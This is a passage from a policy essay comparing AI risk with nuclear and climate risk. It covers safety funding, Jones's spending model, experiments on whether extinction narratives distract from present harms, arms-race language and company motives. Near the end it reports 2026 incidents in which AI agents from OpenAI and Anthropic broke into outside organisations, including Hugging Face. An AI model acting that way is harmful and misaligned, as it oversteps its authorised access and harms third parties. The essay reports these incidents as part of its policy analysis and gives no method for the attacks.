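| Nuclear risk philanthropy | $30–45 million | Recent years | Founders Pledge; Longview Philanthropy | Private grants |
| Public AI safety institutes | £66 million (UK); $10 million (US) | 2025; 2024 | The two governments | Testing and research |
| AI safety philanthropy | Over $100 million | 2024 | Published grants | Research, policy work and training |
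| Company AI safety work | Unknown | – | – | No agreed definition |
| AI investment | $725 billion | 2026, planned | Tom's Hardware | Capital spending by four companies |

Climate finance is more comparable to AI investment than to AI safety grants, because the owner of a solar farm, like an AI company that buys chips, expects to earn money from it. The IAEA's budget is a better comparison for a future AI inspectorate. The agency spends about $200 million a year on verification, and the four technology companies were due to invest that much in less than three hours. AI safety is already well funded by the standard of nuclear philanthropy.

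### Why equal importance doesn't mean equal budgets

Donors influenced by effective altruism often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In an old review, GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, the American charity evaluator asked similar questions about nuclear weapons: how bad the problem is, what anyone can do about it, and who else is working on it. The three parts can be multiplied together to estimate the good that an extra dollar does:

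- **Importance** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that people would solve by increasing resources by 1%.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases the resources.

Suppose two problems are equally important, and solving 1% of either does 10 units of good. In both cases, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of the problem. The first problem already receives $2 billion a year and the second $200 million. An extra $10 million raises spending on the first by 0.5%, which solves 0.05% of it and does 0.5 units of good. The same money raises spending on the second by 5%, which solves 0.5% of it and does 5 units of good, ten times as much.

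The result reverses if the second problem is twenty times less tractable, because the money then does only 0.25 units of good there. Donors sometimes neglect a problem because nobody has a promising way to solve it.

If tractability stays the same as spending grows, an extra dollar does equal good on climate change and AI risk when their budgets are proportional to importance multiplied by tractability. Two equally important problems should therefore get equal budgets only if money works equally well on both. A government that buys solar panels can predict fairly well how much carbon dioxide they will save, but an AI safety researcher may work for years on a method that fails on the next generation of models. That is a good reason to spend less on AI safety at first, or to spend the money on finding out what works.

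Neglectedness is also hard to measure because it depends on which spending is counted. GiveWell noted that governments and the IAEA spend much more on managing nuclear risks than foundations do. If governments spent $4 billion a year, for example, another $45 million in grants would double the philanthropic total but raise overall spending by only about 1%. Similarly, a company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions improves the product and perhaps also makes it safer. Counting that work as safety spending would make AI safety look far less neglected.

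### How much is a smaller chance of death worth?

Importance, tractability and neglectedness help a donor decide where to give the next dollar, but a finance minister needs to know how much to spend in total. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate that total in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starting from the Covid pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so Jones suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

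He admits that nobody showed 4% was the right amount for Covid. A bigger problem with using the comparison to set a budget is that Americans gave up the 4% largely by staying at home, so nobody had to find useful projects to fund. The closest equivalent for AI would be delaying powerful systems and accepting slower growth, rather than paying for research.

The rest of his argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure is a price for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

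Now suppose that a programme would cut each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%:

$10,000,000 × (0.010 − 0.009) = $10,000 per person

For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $3.4 trillion. But the programme is worth this much only if it achieves the cut. If it has a one in ten chance of working, it is worth $1,000 a person, and if it has no chance, it is worth nothing, however large the danger.

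Removing the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 a person. Spread over twenty years, this comes to nearly 6% of output a year, which Jones rounds down to 5%. The calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on the argument, common among people who worry about extinction, that a catastrophe would also prevent trillions of future lives.

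### What drives Jones's result

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model. The baseline in his March 2025 version makes five main assumptions:

- If nobody spends anything, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, at a single moment ten years from now.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of this risk.
- Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part.
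- The rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, or $10 million.
- People place no value on future generations.

If z is total spending measured in years of national output, the remaining risk is:

Risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ᶻ

People in the model keep spending on safety until giving up another dollar of consumption would hurt them more than the extra safety would help. The table shows the share of national output they should spend each year until the danger arrives.

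| Assumption | Best share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The model justified spending an average of 8.1% of output a year, and at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it justified no spending, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

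These figures seem too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output a year for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. The formula implies this would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of its cost. The model appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years of cost, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and optimal spending in the baseline would be zero. The random runs use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases it considers.

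His broader argument survives, but it depends heavily on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it, and nobody knows either number. With a 5% risk, the median AI researcher's estimate in the 2023 survey, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety, and large spending would make sense again. The baseline assumes that about $30 trillion would remove half of the removable risk, and that the first billion dollars would do hardly more than the thousandth billion. In practice, the first billion would probably do much more, because funders can start with the most promising projects.

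A modest programme therefore needs a much smaller reduction in risk to justify its cost. If the United States spent $10 billion a year for ten years, the cost would be about $300 a person, and the programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.997%. Nobody can prove that it would achieve this, but it is far easier to believe than the claim that society could usefully spend 1% of its output, about $300 billion a year in the United States alone.

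Growiec and Prettner reach an even larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even at AI experts' lowest estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. They call the current underinvestment "colossal". But they compare a risky future with a perfectly safe one, so their figure is what society should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk entirely, which nobody can guarantee.

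Another economic paper, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), objects that work like this assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. It argues that economists should also ask what such a system would gain from harming or helping people. If the answer made catastrophe ten times less likely, lowering the risk to 0.1%, the right budget would be zero even under Jones's generous baseline.

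### Could anyone spend the money well?

Three hundred billion dollars a year would pay a million researchers $300,000 each. In 2025, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, including policy work. Training new researchers takes years, and a sudden large increase in funding would mostly raise salaries and pay for weaker projects. On research alone, the field couldn't spend anything close to what Jones's model recommends.

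Other kinds of work can absorb more money because they need equipment and ordinary engineering as well as scarce expertise. Governments could pay to secure the software that runs hospitals and power grids, give independent testers enough compute to examine the largest models, or store protective equipment in case someone uses AI to create a pandemic.

The nuclear field is currently short of money rather than projects. A group of donors including Longview and Founders Pledge recently held its first joint call for proposals. The group received nearly 500 applications and considered proposals worth more than $68 million promising, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that the group funded 12 proposals for a total of $5.44 million, about 8% of the $68 million. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) says the most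 promising nuclear projects need more money than a single donor can provide. These organisations have a reason to call many proposals promising, since they are trying to attract other donors, but even half of that $68 million would be more than six times what they gave.

Funding for AI safety could grow in stages to avoid waste. If governments and donors now spend about $200 million a year, doubling that annually would bring it to $6.4 billion after five years. They could slow down whenever good proposals ran short. But this plan depends on having five years, and a minister who expects dangerous systems within two might reasonably accept more waste to increase spending faster.

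Private money could quickly change the starting point. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the sum. A tenth of that would be many times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Funding on that scale would also make the field depend on a donor whose wealth comes from the company that safety researchers may need to criticise.

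### Would the money come from climate or nuclear work?

So far, the largest funding losses in work on climate change and nuclear weapons have had causes other than the arrival of a new global priority. People in both fields may still fear that one will take their money.

The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear risk reduction, announced in 2020 that it would leave the field. It had aimed to end production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate stockpiles by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation found significant evidence that its grants had made a difference but decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to that goal. Its departure over stalled progress may be a warning to AI donors who set targets that no grant could achieve.

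Public climate finance from rich to poor countries fell by 6% in 2024, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to tight budgets, competing demands and higher interest rates. Development aid, which pays for much of it, then fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). The United States accounted for 70% of that drop. Britain cut its aid to pay for defence, so governments do move money between causes, but current spending on AI safety is much too small to explain losses on this scale. Total climate finance also grew more slowly in 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute this mainly to China, where uncertainty about new pricing rules for renewable power held back investment, so AI does not explain that slowdown either.

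AI spending is more likely to displace other work inside small funds. The Founders Pledge fund that supports work on nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI gave away $1.67 million in 2025. Money it gives to an AI project can't go to a nuclear one, unless the AI project also attracts new donors. Other fields can lose specialists too. If a nuclear inspector or climate negotiator leaves for a better-paid AI job, the loss may not show up in any budget.

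To avoid taking money from other causes, a government could tax AI. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% levy on the four companies' planned investment would raise about $7 billion a year, more than ten times the IAEA's regular budget. The companies would pass some of the cost on to customers, but the levy would give funders no reason to cut grants to climate charities.

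### Who should pay?

For more than thirty years, climate negotiators have argued about how to divide costs fairly. The 1992 climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Under this principle, all countries share the duty to protect the climate, but rich countries should do more because they have produced more of the past emissions and can better afford to act.

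At COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, governments turned the principle into a new finance goal. Rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, and private investment can count towards that sum. The decision also called on all public and private sources to raise the total to $1.3 trillion a year. The International Climate Initiative's *Global Climate Finance Landscape Report* mentions only the larger figure, which makes the rich countries' promise sound more generous than it is. WRI's *Sustainable Finance in 2026* (2026) describes a "Baku to Belém" roadmap for reaching the $1.3 trillion, but the roadmap doesn't oblige any particular country to pay.

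The United States and China are home to most frontier AI developers, so they bear the most responsibility for the risk, and they can also afford to pay for safety. Poorer countries have done almost nothing to create the danger, though their hospitals and banks may be among the easiest targets for an AI-assisted attack. Under the climate principle, the two leading powers and their companies would pay for most of the research and inspection, and help other countries defend themselves. The principle would also justify paying poorer countries to follow any costly rules, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does.

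The principle fits AI less neatly in one respect. Responsibility for climate change has built up over two centuries, so countries can keep arguing about who owes what, whereas most of the danger from AI comes from systems that companies are building now or will build soon. A charge on large training runs could be based on each developer's current activity, without first settling who owes what for the past. It would also cover wealthy companies in poor countries, which a formula based on national income would miss.

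Arms control already has a written formula for sharing costs among countries. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) starts from the UN's scale, which is based on ability to pay, and sets the top rate at 25%. For decades, richer members also covered part of poorer members' share of safeguards costs, but the IAEA has now phased out most of that relief. China pays the second-largest share at the IAEA, although the climate convention treats it as a developing country with no duty to provide finance.

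The formula doesn't ensure that members pay on time. The United States and China together owe 45% of the agency's dues, and both have increasingly paid late (The Korea Times, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, 2026). In June, the agency had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid, according to an EU statement (EEAS, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). In October, Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described reports that the United States was restricting money for two leading non-proliferation agencies. The UN could hardly cover such shortfalls for a new AI body. It is short of cash, and António Guterres has proposed cutting its budget by $40.8 million, to $3.3 billion, for 2027 (Global Issues, *‘Need for UN has never been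 greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026).

An AI inspectorate funded by the same formula would depend for money on the two countries it most needed to inspect. Either could weaken it by paying late, without openly breaking a treaty. Founding members could reduce that risk by paying several years' costs into a reserve before inspections begin. At the IAEA's level of spending on verification, a five-year reserve would cost about $1 billion.

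## Does the comparison change what the public and governments do?

Governments will pay for inspectors and safety research only if voters and officials take the danger seriously, and many people compare AI with nuclear war hoping to persuade them. Critics say the comparison distracts from the damage AI already does, encourages an arms race, or helps AI companies impress investors and hold back competitors. Others think it changes very little, because governments act only after disasters. Researchers have tested the claim about distraction in experiments. The evidence for the other claims is much weaker, because it consists mostly of what people said and the order in which things happened.

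### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Nature* made this objection in a June 2023 editorial, four weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*. It wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI poses today, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and disinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

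*Big bang, low bar* replies to *Nature* with the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint that extinction takes up too much of people's limited attention.

The complaint also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into two claims: that talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that this effect draws attention away from present harms. The paper casts doubt on both. ChatGPT came out six months before the *Statement on AI Risk*, and its success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

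Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. They recruited 10,800 people through an online platform for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

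Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of *present* harms. The last column gives the probability of a change this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

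| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Below 1% |
| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 22% |
| AI could cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 56% |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 37% |
| Likely within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 71% |
| Would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 5.1% |
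| Would matter if they happened (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 67% |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction, and the larger third experiment did not find one. Calculations from the third experiment's published figures indicate that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The three experiments had 69 hypotheses registered in advance, so a few odd results were to be expected.

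In the third experiment, participants also considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. Strangely, they thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. Perhaps many didn't picture extinction literally, or perhaps people give high ratings to anything that sounds bad.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers indifferent to bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and weaker still about governments. Participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding,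 expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas push documented social and environmental harms out of view. Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

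The evidence from governments' actions is mixed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which looks like the displacement of attention from present harms that critics feared. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms. American politicians were evidently still able to legislate against a present harm two years after the *Statement on AI Risk*. The Take It Down Act, adopted a few months after the British change, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

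Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, think every camp narrows the choices for governing AI. They compared three manifestos, one by people who fear extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, and one by critics of AI's present harms. They conclude that the first camp pushes for centralised control, the second rejects regulation, and some in the third come to see reform as futile. This is a fair reading of the manifestos, but three texts can't show how they affected what ministers did.

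### Where does the public rank AI?

Many Americans were worried about AI before the *Statement on AI Risk* came out. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked how concerned they were that various things might end the human race. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, about half about climate change, and 46% about AI. When YouGov repeated the AI question in June 2025, the figure was 43%. Between the two polls, company heads and UN officials compared AI with nuclear war many times, apparently without making the average American more afraid of extinction. Concern might have fallen further without these comparisons, but the polls show no sign of a large effect.

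The gap is much wider when people have to choose. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans in 2023 which of five dangers was most likely to cause human extinction. About four in ten chose nuclear war and fewer than one in twenty chose AI. Yet nearly six in ten agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk* when the organisation showed it to them. Voters who agree that AI belongs on a list with nuclear war may not put it near the top.

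All of these polls came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, claims that three-quarters of Americans fear "we are hurtling toward a precipice". That phrase is the writer's, not a pollster's, and answers on this subject depend heavily on wording, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage.

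### Does nuclear language feed a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. A government that believes it is in a race may cut corners on safety and regulation, or treat a rival's ordinary research as a threat, even if the rival isn't racing. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

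American officials have since adopted the nuclear version of this language. The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to MeriTalk. Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, while neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons reports. In the order launching the Genesis Mission that November, President Trump compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

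It is harder to show that this language caused anybody to race. The Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to scientific research, so it is quite different from the crash programme the commission wanted. Four technology companies planned investment for 2026 equal to more than 2% of American output, compared with about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its height. They were spending this money to sell AI services and keep up with one another, and would probably have done so even if nobody had compared AI to the bomb.

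The real Manhattan Project is a better argument for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Hitler's government decided against a large programme of its own, but the Americans didn't know that and were soon racing a rival that had largely stopped. They carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Gibbons recalls that Einstein came to regret signing the letter more than anything else in his life. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had just discovered fission. But the Americans lacked reliable information about German progress, which is a reason to want inspectors as well as calmer language.

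The same nuclear history can also support restraint. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, argues that AI needs the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War, whereas the commission used the nuclear comparison to call for a faster race. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that American nuclear researchers developed the first formal methods of risk analysis while the United States was racing the Soviet Union. It objects that people now cite an AI race with China as a reason to abandon those methods. If the paper is right, the problem is that people use the nuclear comparison selectively, citing the race but not the caution that accompanied it.

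Some critics would prefer a different comparison. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Her project's essay collection, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, June 2026), argues against that framing. Harding suggests the Space Race instead, which she says diplomats turned into a rules-based framework. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 supports her, but the superpowers signed it while they were still spending heavily to reach the Moon first, so a politician who wanted to beat China could invoke the Space Race as easily as the Manhattan Project.

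The article published by Stanford's CISAC proposes comparing AI to nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. An explosion does its damage at once and in a known place. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and hunger would spread to countries that had taken no part in the war. The article argues that AI is already harming society in this slower way, as disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake media wear down trust.

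Nobody can win a nuclear winter, so comparing AI risk to one would lead officials to think about protecting food, power and information systems rather than about building AI first. But the comparison fits the social harms on António Guterres's list better than it fits an uncontrolled AI system, which might do its damage quickly. Nuclear winter is also less vivid than a mushroom cloud, so campaigners may find it harder to use.

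### Does the comparison serve the companies that make it?

Some of the people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are making fortunes from it. An essay in Undark suggests that warning about a hypothetical threat is much easier for them than dealing with the immediate harms of their products. A warning can also work as advertising, because it implies that the system is very powerful, and strict rules could keep out competitors. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models.

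Some of the companies' behaviour fits this account. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act while Sam Altman was calling for an international inspectorate. A self-interested company would support a distant agency while resisting an imminent law. However, OpenAI's proposed inspectorate would have exempted smaller developers, so it would have hurt mainly newcomers rich enough to catch up.

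Companies have made more obvious use of the race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several examples:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.
- Scale AI, whose chief executive Alexandr Wang warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.
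- In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".
- The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, then started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

None of these people needed to say that AI might cause human extinction. They cited the race when asking for contracts, investment or lighter rules, whereas the extinction comparison usually supports stricter rules. Andreessen, who opposes AI safety regulation, calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, and his firm invests in AI companies. So people with money at stake argue on both sides. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on catastrophic risks, including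 those from AI.

The usual reply to the self-interest objection is that many people who sell no AI products share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and the climate scientist Alan Robock had no obvious reason to promote AI products. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. These cases show that people can hold the belief without profiting from it, but they don't establish what motivates a chief executive, who may sincerely believe the warning and also find it useful.

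A better test is whether companies accept losses because of the danger, and in 2026 some did:

- **OpenAI, August.** It paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*.
- **Anthropic, August.** It stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
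- **OpenAI, September.** It paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters.
- **Meta, September.** Zuckerberg said it had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though he suggested the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

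These delays count against the view that the warnings are only marketing, because a company gains little by advertising a product it won't release. But most of them followed embarrassing security failures, and carrying on could have led to lawsuits or worse break-ins, so the delays were self-protective as well as responsible. They show that companies take some dangers seriously, mainly that their agents will attack outsiders, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies think about extinction.

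On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Altman agreed within an hour. A joint slowdown would cost both companies money, but it would also help whichever company was ahead keep its lead, and the White House was suspicious. Common Dreams, a strongly partisan source, reports that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' appeals for regulation a Trojan horse. The objection that the companies were acting out of self-interest therefore gave a government that disliked regulation a reason to dismiss their warnings.

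The motive behind a warning is a poor guide to the danger, because a person with a selfish motive can still be right. Motive matters more when the company giving the warning also proposes the remedy. Officials can ask who would have to pay for a rule, and whether the company has supported rules that would cost it more than its rivals.

### Do governments act only after disasters?

The *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika published in Russian argues that AI has not yet had a decisive moment, like the atomic bombings of 1945, that turns fear into political action. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that such a clear moment may never come. The destruction of Hiroshima was obvious at once, whereas even a very powerful AI might take years to change the world, and people might recognise the change only gradually.

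The article also describes how hard it was to convince officials that the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. Aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the explosion, yet some senior Americans refused to believe that their monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence. No comparable tool exists for detecting a secret AI breakthrough. A warning event has to persuade people, and officials can explain it away more easily when it is ambiguous.

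Hiroshima frightened both superpowers into acting quickly, but it did not make them cooperate. The Soviet Union launched a crash programme to build its own bomb, and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan.

Governments began protecting the ozone layer before scientists reported the hole in it. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later, but the American negotiator Richard Benedick later wrote that the hole played little part in the talks, because nobody yet knew what had caused it. The hole probably added to public pressure, and firmer evidence helped later when members tightened the rules.

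Leaders have sometimes responded to predicted or fictional disasters. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". Politicians don't always describe their own motives reliably, and both men already knew what one bomb could do to a city. Still, these examples count against the idea that only a real catastrophe can affect a leader.

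The historian Adam Tooze suspects that historical comparisons can have the opposite effect. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people turn to history when they are uncertain and usually choose stories that end well. The nuclear arms race is one of them, because the world survived it. If he is right, telling voters that AI is like nuclear weapons may leave them thinking that somebody will manage it. He offers no data, but the idea is plausible and would be easy to test with headlines like those in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

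The events of 2026 are the nearest thing to a test of whether AI accidents move governments.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump asks some AI companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| 13–14 September | Trump rejects calls for stricter rules and says "whoever wins AI wins" |
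| Late September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |

The order of events leaves it uncertain whether the July break-ins produced the accord and the channel at the end of September. Trump's order on reviewing models, which Ferguson's editors describe as a scaled-back version of an earlier plan, came before the Hugging Face attack. In mid-September, two months after the attack, Trump was still dismissing fears about AI as things that "would never happen", so the break-ins alone can't explain why he signed an accord two weeks later. Amodei's essay, the meeting with Xi Jinping and the further OpenAI incident on 20 September all fell in the same month, and any of them may have mattered. The dialogue with China also grew out of trade talks.

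The incidents probably did make official action more likely. They gave officials something specific to discuss, and an incident channel would have been hard to justify without any incidents. But the steps that followed were modest, with no legal penalties and no limits on what companies may build. A limited response is roughly what one would expect after accidents that alarmed specialists but hurt almost nobody.
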